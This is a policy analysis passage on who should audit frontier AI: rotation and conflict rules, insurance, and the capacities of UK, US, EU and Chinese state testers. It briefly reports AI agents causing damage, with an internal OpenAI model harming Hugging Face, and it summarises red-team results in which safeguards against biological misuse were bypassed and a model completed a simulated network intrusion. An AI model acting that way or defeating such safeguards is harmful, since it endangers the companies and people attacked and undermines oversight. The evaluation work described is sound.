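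The best evidence against relying on rotation comes from Gujarat, where the ordinary rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required auditors to requalify every two years, and made dishonest auditors subject to decertification. Auditors still gave false passes on 29% of readings. Rotation does little if the company chooses the next auditor, because a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win work. It also loses knowledge, since each new team has to learn how a complicated developer works. Rotation is more promising if someone else chooses the next auditor, and overlapping terms could preserve some of the knowledge.

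Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. They give auditors less reason to please a developer in the hope of a job, but frontier AI has few experts, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading an audit. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company, and everyone else would disclose theirs. A subcontractor might still do all the real work while the lead auditor led in name only. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings would help by making that person accountable for them.

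Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, started in December 2025 and has published its first standard, AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest (including financial dependence), and protects their freedom to choose their methods. The forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts with developers.

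Because AEF-1 is voluntary, a developer can reject its terms or hire an evaluator that ignores it. Still, shared terms make it harder for developers to negotiate weaker terms with evaluators one at a time, and there are few enough well-known evaluators that people would notice if they all refused to accept less. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, but it helps readers identify which favourable reports to treat with caution. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would also add an outside check by having the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

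Other professions often limit an auditor's revenue from any one client to 10% or 15% of annual fees, but such limits are harder to apply in frontier AI. To stay under 15%, an auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least seven, and to stay under 10% it needs at least eleven. Frontier AI barely has that many developers, so an auditor would have to earn much of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher, which would let auditors depend more on a single client.

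### Insurers who risk their own money

Auditors could work for insurers, which would have a financial reason to want accurate findings. If a developer had to buy liability insurance, the insurer would pay when the developer's AI caused harm, so it would want to know how likely that was before setting a price. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance for this reason. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that consistently underestimated the risk would lose money.

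Supporters point to older industries. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that America's first mutual fire insurer, founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752, spread ways of preventing fires and encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers act as private regulators because reducing risk lets them offer cheaper policies and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive. Trout and Dattani work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

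Insurance works only if developers are liable for the harm they cause. Without liability, developers have little to insure, and insurers have no claims to pay and so no reason to investigate. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make this point against the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause others. Legislators could address the problem by writing clear liability rules, although developers would presumably resist them.

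Even with liability, insurers may not know enough to set a sensible price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot see which models their customers run, how the customers govern them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' defences. Another post from the Institute for Law & AI attributes this partly to missing data, since most organisations did not have to report attacks and kept quiet about them. Better audits and compulsory incident reports would give insurers some of the information they lack. Insurance is therefore a poor substitute for auditing in the early years, because insurers would depend on auditors to learn the risks.

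The hardest objection is that an insurer's losses are capped. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has good reason to prevent frequent, moderate losses but much less reason to pay for audits of remote catastrophic risks, which frontier AI audits most need to cover.

Catastrophe bonds could raise the limit by spreading a large loss across many more investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer and lose their capital if a defined AI disaster happens. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. Investors would then have their own reason to demand a credible audit.

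Trout (2024) proposes that the government take the insurer's place and charge large developers a compulsory fee that rises with the risk they create. This could discourage recklessness even if no private insurer would cover them. But he acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee for that risk would have to be based on someone's estimate, because no such disaster has ever happened. Developers would have a strong interest in a low estimate, so the government would still need to choose who makes it.

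## Which governments can test frontier AI themselves?

The British and American governments can both test frontier AI models themselves, and developers have let them do so before release. Britain's testers have far more money and a more consistent public record. The European Union has strong legal powers over developers but relies on outsiders for much of its technical expertise. China checks chatbots before the public can use them, though mainly for forbidden content. Government testers aren't paid by developers, so they avoid the main conflict of interest that private auditors have. But they depend on politicians for their budgets and may still need developers to give them access.

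### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is part of DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, AISI has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. By comparison, METR's team inside Anthropic has six people. DSIT also calls AISI the world's leading government body for AI safety and security research. The ministry is judging its own work, but few other public bodies could plausibly make that claim.

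The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. The £1.5 billion is the value of national machines that AISI shares with other researchers, not money it can spend. Priority access still matters because waiting for a supercomputer could delay its tests past a model's release.

AISI gets models before release because developers agree to provide them. It isn't a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model, inspect a company's records or stop a launch. Its staff can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, but the developer decides what to do.

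AISI's published results are the best evidence of what a state can do with this kind of access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described attempts to bypass the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. The testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A developer could truthfully have said that both models had safeguards against biological misuse, and only someone with skilled attackers could have told customers how much those safeguards differed.

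In 2026 AISI's best-known test was a simulated company network in which an attacker had to complete 32 steps in sequence. Such a test is much harder to build than a set of questions because the testers need a working network and a way to record how far each attempt gets. It is also more informative, because a model that can do each step separately may still lose track during a long operation.

AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general sale, completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish in AISI's tests, but ten attempts are too few to predict how often it would succeed. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no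 defenders watching for intruders, and AISI said it couldn't conclude from the test that the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

The institute had already found that the results of such tests depend on how much the tester spends. In a March study of seven models on the same network, raising the computing budget for an attempt tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. In a July briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI said that nobody should interpret a model's cyber risk without knowing the computing budget behind the estimate, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government that runs only low-budget tests could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

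These results show that a state can hire specialists, build a difficult test, get access to a restricted model and publish a finding that the model's developer might not have publicised. They cover two parts of a full audit, what models can do and how well their safeguards hold. AISI has not shown that it can audit a developer's management or search its internal records. The British state has experienced inspectors in other industries, but AISI's access agreements weren't written for inspections.

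### The US center and its changing mandate

The American counterpart has changed its name twice since the start of 2025. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted at the time that the center kept its main tasks of evaluating models and dealing with the industry.

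In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Under the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so the change gave the center no new kinds of systems to test.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's current mandate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for security flaws and hidden behaviour. The center is the industry's main contact in government and is asked to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"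 of American technology abroad. These last two duties give it some reason to go easy on American companies, or at least make it harder to convince foreigners that it hasn't.

#### Access by agreement

Developers have given the center good access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's priorities. The programme then covered all the companies the article counts as major American frontier developers. The center had already completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

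The agreements allow testing that ordinary customers can't do. Developers supply model versions with reduced safeguards, and government staff can test models in classified settings, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. In those settings, testers can use questions that would be dangerous to show a private evaluator.

But any developer can leave. Congress has considered bills to establish the center in law but has not passed one, so an administration could close the center or change its purpose without asking Congress to repeal anything.

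#### A small budget

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, put its operating budget at $15 million. The figures may cover different years or different funding, but the center is small by either one. METR sought the same amount as the lower figure, $10 million, for two of its 2026 workstreams. NIST's page on the center doesn't say how many staff or how much computing power it has.

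Even politicians who support the center think it needs much more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill to give it a legal basis, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would give it slightly more funding than AISI. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, could afford this, so the small budget is a political choice.

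The center has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his shares in the company and moved across the country to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. Burns had the technical background that the center most needs, and his treatment may discourage other researchers at frontier companies from joining.

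#### From public reports to classified tests

In June 2026 the administration moved part of the work to the security agencies. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

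The NSA is a sensible choice for this test because it knows far more about hacking than a small office in a standards agency could. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could still miss a dangerous model if a developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. Because it concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that was unremarkable at hacking but dangerous in biology could fall outside it. Testing for biological risk would remain with the underfunded center.

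Calling the tests "voluntary" may also understate the government's influence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how this affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a test. But such pressure doesn't give the tester a settled right to see anything, or the company a settled way to appeal.

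Soon after the order, officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they set up the new system, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the announcement of the May agreements had already been removed from the government's website. OpenAI, which the center tests, was among those lobbying to preserve the center's role. Companies may prefer a civilian tester they know to an intelligence agency that could slow a release, so their support doesn't prove that the center is strict or lenient.

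Republican Senator Ted Budd objected to the silence. In a letter, he asked the White House to allow the center's research to be published where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also wanted the NSA and the center to work together.

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model six months older, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist some attacks better than other Chinese open models, but the center warned that anyone running a downloaded model can bypass its safeguards.

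The GLM-5.2 report is competent and useful public testing. The center didn't need anyone's permission to do it, because it could download the model. The public has seen much less testing of American models that developers keep private. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the order. It did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A month later, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). There are good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, but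 hiding the procedure is harder to justify, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the government treats all developers alike.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. It can propose that the government test more models, but it is not a testing body and can't order a developer to cooperate.

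Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press later described the reporting arrangement as informal.

Some observers think this could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress its findings. The fear is reasonable because the officials who would receive an unwelcome result also have to promote the American industry, and the center no longer regularly publishes results that would let outsiders notice such interference. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. That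 example suggests an American agency can do all three when Congress gives it the job.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. For models put on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

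The Commission now has four main powers:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- If the information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
- It can require a developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
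- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that refuses access for an evaluation can be fined for the refusal alone, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power, so they cannot test an unreleased model if the company refuses access.

But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so the Commission would have a harder time with one that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

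At the end of 2026 these powers had been in force for less than five months. An investigation would normally begin with a request for information, which the Commission can send without announcing it, so outsiders may not see the early stages of enforcement. Until August the Office mainly published guidelines, templates and a code of practice, which show that it can write rules but not that it can run a hard technical test.

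#### Borrowed experts

In 2025, the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That number is old, and it includes lawyers and people who promote European AI, so the number who can test a frontier model must be much smaller. But the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members that can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which can be enough to start an evaluation.

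In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on subjects including weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation.

Appointing outside experts lets the Commission combine its legal power with private expertise. An appointed evaluator doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for access, as METR and Apollo do under their contracts. But the Commission would be choosing from the same small group of specialists that the developers use, and an organisation that works inside OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement could hardly examine OpenAI for the Commission a month later. The AI Office also needs enough skilled staff to choose good experts and recognise a poor report.

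#### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them use their own staff. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further, and developers that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance another way.

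Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators should assess a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The Code lets a developer skip this outside evaluation if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe with respect to that risk. A developer can also skip it if it searched early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

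The second exception is reasonable for a company that can't find an evaluator. Without it, the rule might block a release because a few specialists were busy. But the exception also makes the requirement weakest where evaluators are scarcest, which may include the field of biological weapons. A developer that offered a low fee, tight restrictions on publication and four days to do the work might well find no evaluator willing to accept. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the developer had searched seriously, and to do that it would have to assess the market for evaluators as much as the model.

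### China's filing system

China has required developers to register public chatbots with the state since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system. In practice, a company applies to a provincial office, which reviews the documents and tries out the service before the national office makes the final decision.

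A national standard lists 31 risks the company has to test for, in five groups. Most concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

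China's system uses a pass mark fixed in advance, which makes it closer to certification than anything in Britain or the United States and also makes mass testing possible. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, though that figure is now old.

However, the pass mark is much better suited to judging a chatbot's everyday content than to preventing rare catastrophes. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude remarks, but even one working set of instructions for a weapon would be too many. The company can also do the security assessment itself or hire someone to do it, so the regulator's own tests check the company's evidence.

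The CAC has considerable legal power. Providers must cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give technical help. The authorities can order changes or suspend a service. But the Measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. Internal agents like OpenAI's would therefore not need a filing in China, even if they could break into another company.

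China has people who could test for more dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its own analysis of frontier risks, covering biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. This work is separate from the filing system. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so foreigners and most Chinese users learn only that a service passed, not how much of the state's technical ability went into the decision.

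### Smaller public testers

Several other countries have institutes that can test models, but on a smaller scale. Canada launched one in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Singapore's is based at a university, and India's is a network of universities and other research bodies. Both can study problems that American developers may neglect, such as how well safeguards work in local languages. Japan's institute mostly writes guidance and methods for testing, and the country's 2025 AI law imposes no fines.

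South Korea has gone furthest in law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter much to a frontier developer. All these institutes can join tests with richer partners and examine models that the public can download or buy access to. They would need the developer's consent or a larger country's help to get deep access to a private American model.

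### The four systems compared

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI and the NSA | EU: AI Office | China: CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | No number on NIST's page for CAISSI; the NSA's experts are additional | More than 125 in 2025, including many who are not testers | No separate figure for AI filings |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million for CAISSI, depending on the source | About €9 million of outside technical help offered in 2025; no separate total for testing | No separate figure for AI filings |
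| Computing power | Priority use of national machines worth over £1.5 billion | No figure on NIST's page for CAISSI | EU supercomputers exist, mainly for research and industry | Content tests need little |
| Access | Unreleased models, by agreement | Unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, by agreement | Can require access to the model, including source code | Public services before launch; internal systems exempt |
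| Legal powers | None over developers | No general power to compel testing; an order rules out compulsory licences | Information requests, evaluations, market restrictions and fines | Can refuse a filing, inspect a provider and suspend a service |
| Published results | Regular reports, including the 32-step network test | Detailed reports on Chinese models; little on private American models since June 2026 | Mostly guidance and the Code of Practice | Names of registered services, without test results |

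## Why are states said to lack the capacity, and does the argument hold?

The argument that states lack the capacity to audit frontier developers is right about most governments today. It is much weaker as a prediction that they can't acquire that capacity, or as a reason to let private auditors decide which systems are safe enough.

Brundage and colleagues write that most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise, adapt to new kinds of model and keep up with private innovation. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls the problem a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures and regulators can't quickly turn legal requirements into technical ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds objections about politics and money. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, says that AI is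 too complex and changes too fast for most government regulators to oversee.

These writers are closely connected. Dean Ball has been a fellow at Fathom, and he and a colleague from Fathom are among Brundage's co-authors. Gillian Hadfield has written with Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, and Ball disclosed in 2026 that OpenAI would be his next employer. Fathom takes no corporate donations. These connections don't make the argument wrong, but the writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

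### Pay and hiring

Ball argues in *What Should Be Done*, a mid-2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, that auditing a frontier developer takes exceptional technical experts, who would be easier to recruit with salaries far above government pay scales, plenty of computing power and a flexible workplace. He adds that the law often forbids agencies to move quickly. The America First Policy Institute also says, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, that the federal government can't attract good AI specialists, which it attributes to burdensome hiring procedures and jobs with little prestige.

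Recruitment notices give some support to the claim that states lack capacity. NIST advertised a technical post at the American testing center under a special hiring authority for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". Its notices for cyber and biology evaluators use the same phrase. The authority lets the agency skip some usual steps, such as ranking applicants, so the notices are also evidence that the government can avoid part of its slow hiring process. They don't show how many posts are empty or how long people stay.

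The terms of the first post may deter people as much as the pay does. A new employee may have to serve a one-year trial, and the job then ends unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone with a secure job at a developer would give up a lot of security to accept those terms. Collin Burns's removal as director also had little to do with pay.

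In his 2025 paper, Ball conceded that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people willing to put up with the obstacles for the sake of public service, so he left hiring off his list of problems unique to government. The American institute was then less than two years old. By mid-2026 he was much more pessimistic. He wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had any experience of frontier AI, and he cited reports that the center's staff were under an order to stop work. Because the deterioration he describes is political, higher salaries alone would not reverse it.

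Governments can also change what they pay. The America First Policy Institute wants agencies to use existing powers to raise technical salaries, and to set up a reserve of specialists who could help without giving up their private careers. The center already recruits guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. If Congress let it pay 50 specialists $1 million a year each, that would cost $50 million, five times the lower estimate of its present budget but half of what Representative Obernolte thinks it needs. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The shortage is real, but a rich state could probably fix much of it if it wanted to.

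### Speed

Hadfield and Clark call the lag between industry innovation and political decisions the "pacing problem." They think AI makes it worse because regulators lack tested methods to adopt. A drug regulator can draw on centuries of statistics and experiment, but many of the methods for predicting and limiting an AI system's behavior have yet to be invented. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to invent them, for example by building software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how well its AI performs. They think the public sector is unlikely to produce such tools. Ball also expects audits to become continuous and partly automated, and doubts that agencies will lead this change.

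The EU's experience partly supports the worry. The EU took three years to enact the AI Act after the European Commission proposed it in 2021. But private organisations can be slow too. Hadfield and Clark report that private European standards bodies began work on the Act's technical standards in May 2023 and were expected to finish in 2026. The AI Office, a public body, led the consultation on the code for general-purpose models, and the code came out in 2025. The comparison is imperfect, since the standards cover many more kinds of AI, but it suggests that moving a task out of government does not guarantee speed.

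The tests also have to change faster than the law does. A statute can require developers to keep a risk below some level and leave the tests to a public or private body that revises them every month. AISI's simulated company network shows that public employees can build difficult new tests, so Hadfield and Clark's doubt about the public sector's ability to invent looks too strong, at least for testing models.

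Delay matters most if a law sets a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by the American center before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if the center didn't finish in time, so an understaffed center would let models through by default. A stricter law could make the developer wait, but then a shortage of testers would delay releases. Ball notes that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so each lost week is expensive.

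However, there are few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks a government assessor could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Ball similarly concedes that, because so few firms build frontier systems, tracking them by law would not require a massive short-term increase in state capacity. A frontier AI regulator may therefore need only a few very good teams.

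### Information and access

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, write that developers hold most of the expertise in frontier safety. They point out that the public learned of the hacking incidents of 2026 only because the companies disclosed them. IFP likewise writes that companies keep much of what they know secret, and that government officials rarely get briefings because too few people are qualified to give them.

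Ball adds that companies won't readily share secrets with a regulator that might use them in an enforcement case or pass them to another agency that would. He thinks companies would trust a neutral private body more, and notes that the Frontier Model Forum already helps them exchange safety information. That seems right for information companies are willing to share. But trust doesn't help with information they want to hide, and private auditors are less able than regulators to get it because they can't compel disclosure.

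Private teams can also lack the capacity to investigate an AI developer. According to the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, outside investigators at OpenAI had six days on site and about $400,000 in donated credits for running models. They reviewed some 1,300 long transcripts but had no direct access to the main internal model or to some of the relevant infrastructure, and parts of the record were missing. They relied heavily on AI agents to get through the material, and the agents were sometimes unreliable. Their answers were only preliminary. A legal duty to keep records and hand them over might have produced the missing records, though more public money would not have.

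Government access also rests on consent in Britain and the United States, though a legislature can change that, as the EU did. The argument about access is much stronger for most states, which host no frontier developer. They can't send inspectors to an office in California, and their main threat is to close their market. The EU can make that threat credibly, but a small country would probably hurt its own businesses more than it hurt the developer. Such a country might do better to rely on an auditor that works internationally. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to obtain licences in many countries at once, and Ball thinks foreign governments would accept a private auditor more readily than an arm of the American state. This international reach is an advantage, though an American auditor would still be subject to American law.

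States have national security information that private auditors can't match. OpenAI writes that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and secure computing. Ball agrees that the government holds most of the relevant knowledge about, for example, foreign attackers trying to break into developers. IFP gives the example of finding out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A private firm would need clearance from the state to start investigating this.

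### Political control and conflicts of interest

Ball's best evidence that politicians will neglect an AI auditor is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties have often supported its work since those controls began in October 2022. Yet he reports that the bureau never received the money it needed, relied on outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut in early 2025. He concludes that Congress might underfund an AI auditor too, even if both parties supported it. He thinks philanthropists would pay for private auditors more readily. But donors can also lose interest, and even METR's plans are small compared with AISI's budget.

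He also worries about who would influence a powerful central regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies have reason to fear competition from AI and could lobby the agency to slow it down, for example by demanding that a licensed professional review an AI's work. Developers would also have influence, because the agency would depend on their knowledge. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) shares the concern about developers but concludes that if regulators defer to industry because they know too little, the remedy is to invest in public expertise. Moving the work to private auditors doesn't remove the problem, since they have their own reasons to defer.

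Freedman hopes private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl calls this fanciful and gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but have become a political issue. A government that licenses verifiers could also threaten to withdraw the licence of one whose findings it disliked. Private auditors would give the facts some protection, especially if several worked independently, but so would a statute protecting a public body's budget, leadership and right to publish. The American center has no such statute, and its name, director and publication policy have changed as a result.

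A government may be biased even when its politics are stable, because it buys AI, promotes its own industry and uses the technology for defence and espionage. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA helps set the classified cyber benchmarks and also has the final say on which models meet them, with no outside check. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that the White House will share a model with federal agencies and trusted corporate partners after testing it. The testers would therefore work for the same government as some of the model's first users.

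The dispute over Fable 5 shows why a neutral examiner would be useful. Within days of the model's launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to it, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous, said rival models could do the same, and complained that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, concludes that "we have no neutral way to settle it".

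A government with few experts can still stop a product, and may do so for bad reasons. Ball writes that in the same case, the administration didn't know which safeguards would satisfy it, so it would keep refusing whenever a company asked to release a comparable model. A private audit might have informed the administration's decision, but only if the government had employed someone able to understand it.

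Brundage and colleagues have another reason to give private auditors the main role: it keeps any one institution from having too much power over AI. This concern applies even if states are competent. A very capable state is, if anything, more worrying, because it could examine every developer in detail and use what it learned against critics or rivals. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accepts that greater regulatory capacity brings a risk of abuse, but considers that capacity probably fundamental to any kind of regulation that can keep up. The risk gives courts, legislatures and private auditors good reason to watch the public body, but it doesn't justify keeping that body ignorant.

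### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that states lack capacity may mean that states lack it now, can't build it in time, or have less of it than private auditors. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and they support different policies.

The first is true of most states and partly true even of the strongest. Britain can test models well, and the United States has relevant expertise spread across its agencies, but neither has shown that it can audit a whole company. This lack of capacity would justify hiring private auditors while the state trains its own, but not handing them the work permanently.

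The history of regulation suggests that states can build the capacity they lack, but slowly, so whether they can do it in time depends on how soon it is needed. The United States made some aviation certification compulsory in 1926, with the support of industry leaders who believed aircraft could not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. It raised those standards significantly only after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. American drug regulation also grew in stages, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came after the thalidomide disaster of 1957–61. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies now make the final judgement. Regulators developed the skills to carry out the duties legislatures gave them, but in aviation and medicine many people died while this was happening.

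The British and American AI institutes grew faster than this. They hired respected technical staff within about two years, though learning to inspect a company's management and records would take longer. Private auditors have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges. If AI becomes very dangerous within a year, neither sector will be ready. If states can't catch up, that supports a lasting private role in testing, under public supervision.

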